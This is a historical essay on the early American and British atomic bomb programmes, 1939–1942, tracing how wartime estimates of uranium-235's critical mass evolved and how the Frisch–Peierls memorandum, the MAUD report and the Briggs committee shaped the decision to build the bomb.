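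In July, Szilard's graphite calculations made a chain reaction look more likely to him, and he began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and Wigner drove out to Long Island to ask him for help. Einstein had not heard of a chain reaction before but quickly grasped what it implied. They first planned a letter to Belgium, then decided to write to President Franklin Roosevelt after Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew him, offered to deliver the letter by hand. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

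Einstein's claims about a bomb were cautious. According to Gosling's summary of the letter, Einstein thought it probable that a chain reaction in uranium could produce large amounts of power, but only "conceivable" that it would lead to "extremely powerful bombs". He also believed that the German government was supporting such research, and he urged the United States to do the same.

Szilard was more explicit in a memorandum of 15 August that went with the letter. He wrote that all the work so far concerned slow neutrons, and that it was "an open question" whether a chain reaction would also work with fast ones. If it did, he wrote, extremely dangerous bombs would be easy to build. He thought they would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a ship could carry one into a port. Much of the memorandum was about other matters, including power stations, radioactive materials for medicine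 and the need for a stock of uranium ore.

Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, after Germany had invaded Poland. The president was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium. It met two days later under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

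The physicists had planned to ask the government only for its approval and to raise funds privately. When an Army officer, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed, Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. Adamson gave a long speech about how morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner answered politely that, if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

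The committee promised $6,000 but did not provide it until the spring of 1940. Szilard complained that from the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Lack of money was one reason, and Union Carbon and Carbide had refused to lend him the graphite. But Pegram had also thought that little could be done until the autumn because Fermi was away for the summer, and Fermi preferred to work on cosmic rays while he waited for the graphite. The work did not yet need factories, and a few thousand dollars and more urgency could have saved several months.

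### What nobody had measured by early 1940

Even the basic figures for a reactor were uncertain. The Paris and New York groups still disagreed about the number of neutrons per fission, and Fermi could not measure how many neutrons graphite absorbed until money arrived to buy the graphite. Nobody had yet made plutonium, so nobody knew whether it would split. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote to Szilard that a reactor would produce a new element that might be fissionable, a possibility neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of.

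The most important unknown for a uranium bomb was the fission cross section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons. Without it and the number of neutrons that each fast fission releases, physicists could not calculate how much of the isotope a bomb would need, or whether any amount would explode. Francis Perrin in Paris and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham made the first calculations of critical mass in 1939, but these were for ordinary uranium and gave results in tons. To measure the cross section, experimenters needed a sample rich in uranium-235, and Nier's instrument could produce only traces. Unless a theorist could guess the value closely enough, they would have to separate much more of the isotope before they knew whether it could be used in a bomb.

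## How the estimated critical mass fell from tons to kilograms, 1939–1945

The estimated critical mass fell from about 40 tonnes in May 1939 to 0.6 kg in March 1940, partly because the first figure was for natural uranium oxide and the second for pure uranium-235. The estimate for uranium-235 then rose. A British committee put it between 9 and 43 kg in 1941, and physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, put it at about 60 kg in 1943. The modern value for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kg.

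### The balance of neutrons

All these estimates involve calculating the critical radius, at which fission throughout a sphere produces just enough neutrons to replace those that escape through its surface.

Peierls published a general method for finding this radius in October 1939. *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, by the physicist Cameron Reed, explains that Peierls combined the cross sections and the number of neutrons per fission into a single number between 0 and 1. The number is near 0 when each fission releases barely more than the one neutron needed to continue the chain, so the sphere must be large, and near 1 when each fission releases many neutrons and a small sphere is enough. Peierls found a formula for each extreme, but he had no reliable measurements to put into them and gave no critical mass.

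Uranium-235 lies almost exactly in the middle, at 0.51. Reed put modern values into both formulas and averaged the results. The average radius was only 4.6 percent larger than the one from diffusion theory, the later standard method, which treats neutrons as spreading through the metal much as heat does. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) says that Peierls tried to improve on an earlier method by Perrin but did worse. But an error of 4.6 percent in the radius changes the mass by only about 14 percent, far less than the uncertainty in the measurements.

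The critical radius is proportional to the neutron's mean free path, the average distance it travels before hitting a nucleus. Szilard had found a similar relation in his draft on hollow spheres. If every collision causes a fission, the critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross section. Doubling the cross section halves the mean free path and the critical radius, which reduces the mass to an eighth.

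In real uranium, fast neutrons bounce off nuclei more often than they split them. The formula that physicists used at Los Alamos therefore contained two distances. Apart from a correction factor, it was:

R ∝ √(λf × λt ÷ (ν − 1))

Here R is the critical radius, λf is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, and λt is roughly the average distance it travels before a collision changes its direction. ν is the number of neutrons released per fission. One of them has to replace the neutron that caused the fission, which leaves ν − 1 to make up for losses. According to the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick, a critical sphere of uranium-235 has a radius of 8.8 cm, while λf is 17 cm and λt is 4 cm. A neutron that flew straight would probably leave the sphere before causing a fission. Because it usually bounces first, it stays inside longer and has more chances to cause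 one.

### Perrin's 40 tonnes

In May 1939 Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass for fast neutrons in a uranium compound. His estimate was about 40 tonnes, or 12 tonnes if a surrounding layer of another material reflected some of the escaping neutrons back into the uranium (Reed, *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*).

Perrin's figures were for uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes. They were wrong even for that material, because no amount of natural uranium sustains a chain reaction with fast neutrons.

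### From ten barns to 600 grams

Otto Frisch moved to Birmingham in the summer of 1939. He and Rudolf Peierls were officially enemy aliens, but the British let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. In early 1940 Frisch asked Peierls about a bomb made of pure uranium-235, which Peierls apparently had not considered before. In March they wrote up their answer for the British government.

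Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, said that nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaved with fast neutrons. They argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission, and they assumed a fission cross section of 10 barns, 2.3 neutrons per fission and no appreciable scattering. The rest was short enough to check by hand:

1. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, uranium-235 has about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre.
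2. If each nucleus presents a target of 10 barns, or 10⁻²³ square centimetres, a neutron travels 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) = 2.6 cm on average before it causes a fission.
3. For 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's theory gives a critical radius of about 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm.
4. A sphere of that radius has a volume of 39 cubic centimetres and weighs about 580 grams, which they rounded to 600.

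Frisch and Peierls suggested that about 1 kg would be a suitable size for a bomb. They estimated that 100,000 thermal diffusion tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take 10 days to produce 1 kg and 460 days to produce the true critical mass of 46 kg.

The guess of 10 barns mattered more than anything else in the calculation, because the critical mass depends on the cube of the cross section. Later in 1940 Frisch and Ernest Titterton measured the cross section in Birmingham and got 2.3 barns. With this value, the same calculation gives nearly 50 kg, about 80 times the original estimate. That is close to the true value only by luck, since the modern cross section of 1.24 barns gives about 300 kg in the same calculation.

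The 300 kg figure is too high, because the memorandum's other assumptions erred in the opposite direction. Uranium metal has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and correcting the density alone reduces the figure to about 190 kg. Each fission by a fast neutron releases nearly 2.6 neutrons, and scattering keeps them in the metal for longer, both of which reduce the critical mass further.

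### Was ten barns a reasonable guess?

Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a gross underestimate but argues that choosing 10 barns for the fission cross section of uranium-235 was "not unreasonable at the time". Mark Chadwick thinks Frisch and Peierls were influenced by a measurement from Paris, which gave a cross section of 10 to 11 barns for all collisions between fast neutrons and natural uranium. They believed that almost every collision with uranium-235 caused a fission, which would make its fission cross section nearly equal to its total cross section.

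*Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is more critical, calling two of the assumptions physically wrong. It says that Frisch and Peierls ignored a scattering cross section that physicists knew to be large, and that they invented a fission cross section twenty times the known one. According to Mark Chadwick, these were largely the same mistake, because Frisch and Peierls had counted scattering as fission.

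The known value came from Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and appeared in Bohr and Wheeler's paper of September 1939. Tuve could use natural uranium because neutrons below about 1 million electronvolts hardly ever split uranium-238, so nearly all the fissions they cause come from uranium-235. At 0.6 million electronvolts, he found a fission cross section of 0.003 barns for natural uranium. Dividing this by the small share of uranium-235 in natural uranium gives about 0.4 barns for that isotope. Frisch and Peierls knew Bohr and Wheeler's paper but seem to have missed this number.

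James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed the conflict and concluded that the memorandum's critical mass was too small, but he suspected that Tuve's value for the cross section was too low as well. Bohr expected the cross section for fast neutrons to be at most the actual area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns, and Chadwick saw no reason for it to be as low as Tuve's 0.4 barns. Chadwick was right on both counts, since the modern value at Tuve's energy is about 1.1 barns. He started a programme at Liverpool, with Frisch, to measure the cross section.

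The guess therefore seems poorly supported by the published evidence, which was itself poor. It may also have been fortunate. With Tuve's 0.4 barns, the memorandum's method gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes. Even the later Los Alamos formula, which allows for scattering, gives roughly three-quarters of a tonne. Either result could have persuaded Frisch and Peierls that a bomb was impractical.

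In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed judges Frisch and Peierls's analysis "fundamentally sound" despite their low estimate of the critical mass, 600 grams. This is fair to their main idea, that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 could cause an explosion before the metal flew apart. They also explained that slow neutrons could not, because a slow-neutron reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow appreciably. By their estimate, a fast one would grow at least 25,000 times as quickly. Neither conclusion depended on the 600-gram figure.

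### Better measurements, larger masses

By the summer of 1941, the Liverpool group had measured cross sections of 2.1 barns for neutrons of about 0.35 million electronvolts and 1.5 barns for neutrons of about 0.8 million. The modern values are 1.2 and 1.1 barns. For faster neutrons, Egon Bretscher in Cambridge could show only that the cross section was below 2.8 barns, and he wrote that improving the measurement would require enriched uranium.

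The MAUD Committee used the new measurements to calculate two critical masses, a "most likely" 9 kg and a "pessimistic" 43 kg. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) gives the committee's figure as 10 kg. For the pessimistic case, the committee reduced the fission cross section by a quarter, the number of neutrons per fission by a sixth, and the transport cross section, which determines λt, by 30 percent. Together, these modest changes made the mass nearly five times as great.

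American estimates varied even more. In November 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton gave a range of 2 to 100 kg. According to Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer*, the British report had strongly influenced Compton's, so this was not a fully independent check. Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer estimated 5 kg in February 1942. In June, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research agency, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, put the figure at 5 to 10 kg.

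| Date | Estimate by | Material | Fission cross section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Natural uranium oxide | – | – | 40 tonnes; 12 with a reflector |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Uranium-235 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, most likely | Uranium-235 | 2 | 3 | 9 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, pessimistic | Uranium-235 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 kg |
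| November 1941 | Compton's committee, one case | Uranium-235 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 kg |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | Uranium-235 | – | – | 5 kg |
| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Uranium-235 | – | – | 5–10 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, Los Alamos | Uranium-235 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 kg |
| October 1943 | Hans Bethe, Los Alamos | Uranium-235 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 83 kg |
| Modern value | Computer simulation | Uranium-235 | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 kg |

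When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the theorist Robert Serber gave the new arrivals a course of lectures, later known as the *Los Alamos Primer*. He showed that the simplest version of diffusion theory gave a critical mass of 200 kg, and that a more exact treatment reduced it to 60 kg. The simple version assumes that the density of neutrons falls to zero at the surface of the sphere. But neutrons are still streaming out there, so the calculation is more accurate if the density reaches zero some distance outside. Reed (2026), in *Equivalence of the Peierls and Serber Wartime Expressions for the Critical Radius*, found that Serber's approach and Peierls's 1939 approach become identical when each fission releases only about one neutron.

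Oppenheimer gave the same 60 kg at the laboratory's opening conference in April. Mark Chadwick got 77 kg using Oppenheimer's formula and constants, and he wonders whether the difference reflects Oppenheimer's well-known carelessness with arithmetic. A month before the conference, the physicist Richard Tolman had estimated 30 kg, give or take 15.

New measurements sometimes made the estimates less accurate. In the autumn of 1943 Fermi lowered his figure for neutrons per fission from 2.2 to 2.0. Oppenheimer told Groves that this small change increased the material required by 40 percent, and Bethe's estimate for a bare sphere rose to 83 kg. But Fermi's first figure had been more accurate. Los Alamos first had accurate values in the middle of 1944, when its own experimenters measured about 2.4 for slow neutrons.

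The 1943 estimate of 60 kg was fairly close to the modern value of 46 kg because two errors partly cancelled. The assumed fission cross section was too high, which lowered the estimate, and the assumed number of neutrons released per fission was too low, which raised it. The uncertainty in many of the nuclear constants had been as much as 25 to 50 percent, and by 1945 physicists had reduced it to less than 10 percent.

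### What Heisenberg knew

According to a popular story, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg calculated far too high a critical mass in 1939 and so discouraged Germany from building a uranium bomb. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes this story from the New York Times of 2005. The evidence for it comes mostly from what Heisenberg said after the war in Europe ended.

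In the summer of 1945 the British held Heisenberg, Hahn and eight other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August they heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe it, and said the Americans could not have tons of pure uranium-235. When Hahn asked why Heisenberg had always told him that 50 kg would be enough, Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself.

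After a second broadcast convinced him, Heisenberg explained to Hahn how such a bomb might work. He started from the 80 doublings that turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, and took the distance between collisions to be 6 cm. A neutron that changes direction at random after each collision ends up, typically, at a distance equal to one step multiplied by the square root of the number of steps:

6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

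Heisenberg said that a sphere with this radius would weigh about a ton, but it would weigh about 13 tonnes. His larger mistake was to assume that the sphere had to be big enough to keep a neutron's descendants inside for all 80 generations. A chain reaction can grow even if many neutrons escape, as long as more than one neutron per fission causes another fission.

On 14 August Heisenberg lectured to his colleagues, using a proper theory to calculate a critical radius of 6.2 cm, which corresponds to just under 20 kg of uranium. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* concludes that he had independently reproduced the Los Alamos calculation of 1943, as far as his knowledge of the fission cross section allowed, and that he had apparently never done a calculation for a bomb before.

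The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg made the error in 1940, when he used the random-walk argument to conclude that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and that he never reconsidered. Rose also believed that Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he could. The writer Thomas Powers had claimed in 1993 that Heisenberg deliberately killed the project.

Rose based part of his case on a report that Heisenberg wrote for German Army Ordnance in December 1939. Heisenberg considered a uranium sphere with a neutron source inside it, and calculated the ratio of escaping neutrons to neutrons supplied by the source. His formula gives a ratio of 1.4 at half the critical radius and 6.4 at nine-tenths of it, and the ratio grows without limit as the sphere approaches the critical size. Meyer and Schwarz point out that Rose mistook the neutrons from the source for neutrons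 from fission, and so wrongly thought Heisenberg's criterion was confused. Heisenberg also wrote in his report that only almost pure uranium-235 would explode.

There is also direct evidence against Rose. An anonymous report to Army Ordnance in early 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kg. Meyer and Schwarz, like the historian Mark Walker, attribute the estimate to Heisenberg. That attribution is an inference, but it fits Hahn's memory of 50 kg and two later recollections. In one, Heisenberg told a field marshal in June 1942 that a bomb to destroy London would be about the size of a pineapple. In the other, he told the inventor Manfred von Ardenne that a few kilograms would be enough.

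Meyer and Schwarz have more trouble explaining why Heisenberg then talked of tons. They suggest that he suspected the British were listening and hid what he knew, so that Germany could bargain with its supposed lead in reactor research. But a month earlier, when a colleague had asked whether there were microphones, Heisenberg had laughed and called the British too old-fashioned for that. Meyer and Schwarz also think he used the random-walk calculation to simplify the physics for Hahn, who was a chemist. This is hard to accept, because he was explaining a bomb that he now knew existed, and the simplified calculation implied that it was far too heavy to drop.

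Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, drew a simpler conclusion from the two explanations at Farm Hall. He said they prove that Heisenberg "did not work on a bomb" (quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*). The first shows that Heisenberg did not know essential facts, and the second shows that he could have worked them out if he had tried. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, similarly thinks that Heisenberg had made only a rough estimate, spent three years on other things and forgotten it. Gottstein knew Heisenberg and writes in his defence, but his explanation accounts for both the estimate of kilograms in 1942 and the estimate of tons in 1945 without assuming deception. Neither his explanation nor the estimates themselves show why Heisenberg never did the calculation.

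A mistaken estimate of the critical mass was probably not why Germany failed to build a bomb. The German estimate in 1942 was 10 to 100 kg, with the same upper limit as the American estimate of 2 to 100 kg a few months earlier. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg's group had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too many years and too much industry to affect the war.

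### Groves and the factor of ten

On 5 October 1942, less than three weeks after taking over the Manhattan Project, Groves met Compton and about fifteen of his senior scientists in Chicago, including Fermi, Szilard and Wigner. He wanted to know how much plutonium or uranium-235 a bomb would need, because the answer would determine the size of the factories. The scientists explained the theory and gave him a figure. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoirs, Groves recalls asking how accurate it was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, and was "horrified" when they calmly told him it was correct within a factor of ten.

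Groves explained that if the estimate was 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pounds. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

The scientists had good reason to be cautious. A few weeks later Oppenheimer wrote to Peierls that the fission cross section of uranium-235 was about 2 barns, with an uncertainty of half a barn. With the other constants Oppenheimer used in 1943, the critical mass at 1.5 barns is more than three times the critical mass at 2.5 barns. The number of neutrons per fission was also uncertain, and nobody had measured it for plutonium.

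Groves had to decide how large a factory to build without knowing how much material a bomb needed. A factory designed to produce enough for one bomb a month would produce enough for ten if the scientists' estimate was ten times too high, but would take ten months to produce enough for one if the estimate was ten times too low. A larger factory would protect against a low estimate but could waste a great deal of money and labour, which were scarce in wartime. After a long discussion, he accepted that nobody could give him a better estimate.

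Groves had to decide how large to make the uranium enrichment plants long before anyone could reliably measure the critical mass. The surest way to measure it is to bring pieces of the material together and watch how the neutrons multiply, which requires nearly enough material for a bomb. Los Alamos received the first metal spheres of enriched uranium from the plants in October 1944 and the larger ones only in April 1945.

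## 1940–1942: British analysis and the American decision

### What else Frisch and Peierls argued

Along with their 600-gram estimate, Frisch and Peierls sent the British government a companion paper in March 1940 that described the bomb as a weapon, without equations. They expected it to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably to destroy life across the centre of a big city, while radioactive material drifting downwind might kill people several miles away. They called it "practically irresistible" because no structure could withstand it. They also thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, since it would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

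They argued for building the bomb anyway because Germany might get one. They had no evidence of a German bomb project, but all the theory was in print, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. If Germany got the bomb, no shelters would be effective on a large scale, and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so Britain could not wait for proof of a German bomb before starting.

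Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The larger true value made a bomb harder and more expensive to build, but it also strengthened the case for not waiting, because a country that started late would need longer to catch up. They named the critical size as their only uncertainty and asked the government to have a small amount of uranium-235 separated at once to settle it, which was a much smaller request than a factory.

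Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who ran their department in Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. The MAUD Committee, set up to study the idea, first met on 10 April 1940, according to the bookseller Ptak (2008). Its name came from a telegram in which Niels Bohr asked Frisch to pass on his words to "Cockcroft and Maud Ray Kent". According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British took "Maud" for a cryptic reference to something atomic, but she was the former governess of Bohr's children.

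### What the MAUD Committee established

The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 they had concluded that a uranium-235 bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war, and they asked that the work get the highest priority.

The committee had several kinds of evidence. Measurements at Liverpool had replaced Frisch and Peierls's guess at the fission cross section. Experiments on gaseous diffusion had gone nearly as far as they could on a laboratory scale, and engineers from Imperial Chemical Industries and Metropolitan-Vickers had advised on the timetable for a plant. To estimate the damage a bomb would do, the committee looked at the munitions ship that blew up in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 with about 2,300 tons of explosives aboard. The explosion had destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

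Nobody had yet seen an explosive chain reaction, and the committee admitted that it could not test the main principle on a small scale. The 20-stage model of the separation plant was also untested. The members relied on their judgement that no likely error in the critical size would overturn their conclusion. They were right, although the true figure was about five times their best estimate.

The committee warned that any capable physicist would probably think of the same approach, and that delaying a decision would delay the bomb by the same amount. It also noted that the Americans were putting most of their effort into producing energy from uranium.

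### The Uranium Committee and its reactors

Lyman Briggs's committee in Washington mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb in its first report to Roosevelt, in November 1939, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. But the materials it requested, 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, were for testing whether graphite would work as a moderator. When the committee met again in April 1940, its members knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation and waited for Fermi's measurements on graphite.

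In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee to organise science for the military. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, had proposed it and became its head. Gosling writes that, with France about to fall, Bush got the president's approval in less than ten minutes. The Uranium Committee now reported to Bush, who barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons. This excluded Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Teller, though Briggs allowed a member to consult Wigner and Teller.

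That same month, Briggs's advisers estimated that the next reactor experiments would cost about $140,000. Columbia received a $40,000 contract in November. A year later Bush's organisation had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

The preference for reactors was reasonable at first, since a reactor did not need isotope separation. Ord argues that the US programme overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it. Szilard had raised the possibility in August 1939, and Gosling writes that physicists knew by early 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons. But officials took little account of this in their plans.

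By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, was complaining that the work was too slow. The physicist Karl Compton passed Lawrence's views to Bush and added that the British were ahead. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review under Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, though Smyth says Briggs himself had requested the review.

The reviewers reported on 17 May. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton called for a much stronger effort over the next six months, chiefly to achieve a chain reaction in natural uranium. He listed three military uses: radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory, engines for ships and submarines, and bombs, which he hardly expected before 1945. He described the chain reaction only in terms of fission by slow neutrons, although Frisch and Peierls had explained fourteen months earlier why slow neutrons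 could not drive a bomb. He wrote that isotope separation did not need the same "urgent emphasis" as natural uranium, but the MAUD Committee concluded almost the opposite two months later.

Bush had wanted to know whether uranium would be useful in a war that the United States might soon enter. He added engineers to the Academy committee and asked again. On 11 July they endorsed the first report and said they could not promise any immediate applications.

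### The papers in Briggs's safe

The British had meanwhile been sending their results to Briggs and hearing nothing back, so in August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why. He found that Briggs, whom he called "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the MAUD report went to the Americans around March, but the MAUD Committee did not finish it until July, so anything Briggs received in March must have been an earlier paper.

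Oliphant spoke to the Uranium Committee and then went to see Lawrence. In September, Lawrence and Arthur Compton took the case to James Conant, by then Bush's closest colleague on uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014), Conant told them he had argued for setting the project aside until after the war. But now that they had brought him plans for a definite weapon, he said, the United States had to make it first, and would get nowhere "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

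Ord describes the American programme as stuck for three years in a badly run committee with few resources. By Smyth's dates, Bush took the work away from the committee after a little over two years. Ord's account of Briggs and Oliphant draws on a history by the journalist Richard Rhodes. *Nuclear fission*, written by physics historians, warns that Rhodes sometimes takes a "jaundiced view" of the early pace because he writes with later events in mind. Compton's outside reviewers had also put reactors first, and they congratulated Briggs's committee on its "excellent progress". Smyth also treats the committee gently, but he became a member in 1941.

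Briggs's decision to lock up the British papers is harder to excuse. Compton's reviewers met Briggs's committee on 30 April 1941. The reviewers had heard that some British experts were more optimistic than they were, but the British experiment they described used heavy water and concerned reactors. If Briggs already had papers on the fast-neutron bomb, he could have prevented the largest gap in the reviewers' report by showing them the papers.

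Bush and Conant had already received a draft of the MAUD report in July, before Oliphant's visit. It came from their liaison office in London, within days of the disappointing second Academy report. Oliphant's main contribution was to persuade Lawrence, who then helped to persuade Conant. Conant had probably seen the draft by then, but it had apparently not been enough to change his mind.

### The decision before Pearl Harbor

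On 9 October 1941 Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, and stressed how uncertain the findings were. Roosevelt told Bush to go as fast as possible with research and development, but to come back for permission before building production plants. He said he could find the money, and he confined discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant.

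Compton's committee delivered its third report (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) on 6 November. This time the committee made an explosive reaction in uranium-235 its "special objective", and suggested that such explosions might dominate military action within a few years. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant told the uranium section on Bush's behalf that there would be an "all out" effort and a new organisation to run it.

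The attack on Pearl Harbor therefore did not cause the decision to try to build a bomb. But that decision covered only research, engineering plans and pilot plants, for which Bush requested four or five million dollars on 16 December. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in June 1942, six months after the country entered the war. Even before the attack, the United States was preparing for war, and Bush's organisation existed because he and Roosevelt expected one. Fear of a German bomb had motivated the work since Szilard first approached the government.

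### How much difference the MAUD report made

The Department of Energy calls the MAUD report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible, and attributes its influence partly to the standing of the committee's scientists, whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all trusted. The order of events supports this view. Two Academy reports had failed to give Bush a case for a bomb, and he took the MAUD report to Roosevelt four weeks before the third was ready.

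American interest was already growing, though. In July, Bush's organisation had approved another $267,000 on the basis of the first Academy report. Smyth writes that Compton and Lawrence asked for the third review because of new measurements of uranium-235 and growing confidence in isotope separation. The May report had recommended another review in about November 1941, so one was due even without the British, but its planned purpose was to help decide whether to go on with beryllium experiments and a heavy-water plant.

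The United States would therefore probably have expanded its uranium work in 1942 even without the British analysis, with a reactor as the immediate goal. The British made the bomb the goal and got the question to Roosevelt sooner. How much sooner is unknown, but the main graphite experiment was not due to finish until July 1942, and Bush might well have waited for its results before going to Roosevelt.

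The third Academy report agreed with the British conclusion, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been if neither group had known the other's work. Lawrence, who sat on Compton's committee, had heard the British results from Oliphant. Sources disagree on whether the committee also received the British report. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* says that it did, while Smyth says that it did not and presents the Academy report as independent confirmation.

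### Plutonium as a second route

Two discoveries at Berkeley made the American interest in reactors much more relevant to a bomb. In 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson bombarded uranium with neutrons and chemically identified element 93, neptunium. Glenn Seaborg's group then showed that neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium, which they identified in February 1941. By May, Seaborg had found that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235.

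A reactor could now produce bomb material as well as power. The plutonium route improved the odds of making a bomb more than another method of isotope separation would have, because it did not require isotope separation. If graphite turned out to absorb too many neutrons for a reactor to work, the uranium-235 route would be unaffected. But the two routes were not entirely independent. Both required an explosive chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had yet measured how many neutrons plutonium released in fission.

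Plutonium seems to have mattered less to the 1941 decision than to the chances of carrying it out. The British physicist John Cockcroft had suggested investigating it in December 1940, in a letter that reached Lawrence, but his colleagues had too few people to pursue it alongside uranium-235. The third Academy report did not mention a plutonium bomb, which Atomic Archive calls surprising. When Bush divided up the work in December 1941, Compton got permission, "as an afterthought" in Smyth's words, to explore making plutonium in a reactor. Smyth adds that people often left plutonium out of the records to keep it secret, so they may have taken it more seriously than the documents suggest.

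### From pilot plants to the Manhattan District

In March 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt an optimistic progress report, and the president replied that time was "very much of the essence". On 14 May Conant listed five methods that he considered about equally likely to succeed. Three separated uranium-235, by centrifuge, gaseous diffusion or magnetic field, and two made plutonium, in reactors moderated with graphite or heavy water. Taking all of them to production would require $500 million, at least a hundred times what Bush had estimated in December for research and pilot plants.

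Conant thought the case for spending so much depended on whether atomic bombs would be decisive or merely add to existing weapons. If they were decisive, there was almost no limit to what the country should spend, but nobody knew how effective they would be. He also feared that dropping any one method might cause a serious delay, and that Germany might already be ahead.

On 13 June Bush and Conant recommended going ahead, in a report that described four methods as feasible. They and General Wilhelm Styer, who was following the work for the Army, argued that if competent scientists saw four workable methods, an enemy with enough time could succeed too. They warned that the programme would take scientists and scarce materials from other war work, and proposed starting with the parts that interfered least with that work.

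Roosevelt approved the report on 17 June. The next day the Army told Colonel James Marshall to set up an engineering district for the work, and this officially became the Manhattan District on 13 August. Groves took charge of the Army's side on 17 September. Six days later the officials responsible for the project created a small Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired it, and Groves was to carry out its decisions.

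## 1942–1945: producing the material and designing the bombs

### Backing every method at once

In May 1942 Conant thought that five ways of making fissile material were about equally likely to succeed. He and the other leaders of the research met on 23 May and could not identify the best one. According to Gosling, they recommended building a pilot plant for each method while planning for full production, since money was available and the outcome of the war might depend on the result.

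Management researchers call this a parallel strategy. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* explains that it can give managers better information before they choose, keep their options open and protect them if one approach fails. Lenfle, who studies how organisations manage innovation, compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's later programme to build submarine missiles. He argues that Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project's managers explored several solutions at once because they faced uncertainties that nobody could foresee.

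The experts changed their minds so often that a single choice would probably not have lasted a year:

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Gaseous diffusion only |
| May 1942 | Conant | Five methods about equally likely |
| Autumn 1942 | Conant's committee of research leaders | Considered staking everything on the electromagnetic method, until Conant talked them out of it |
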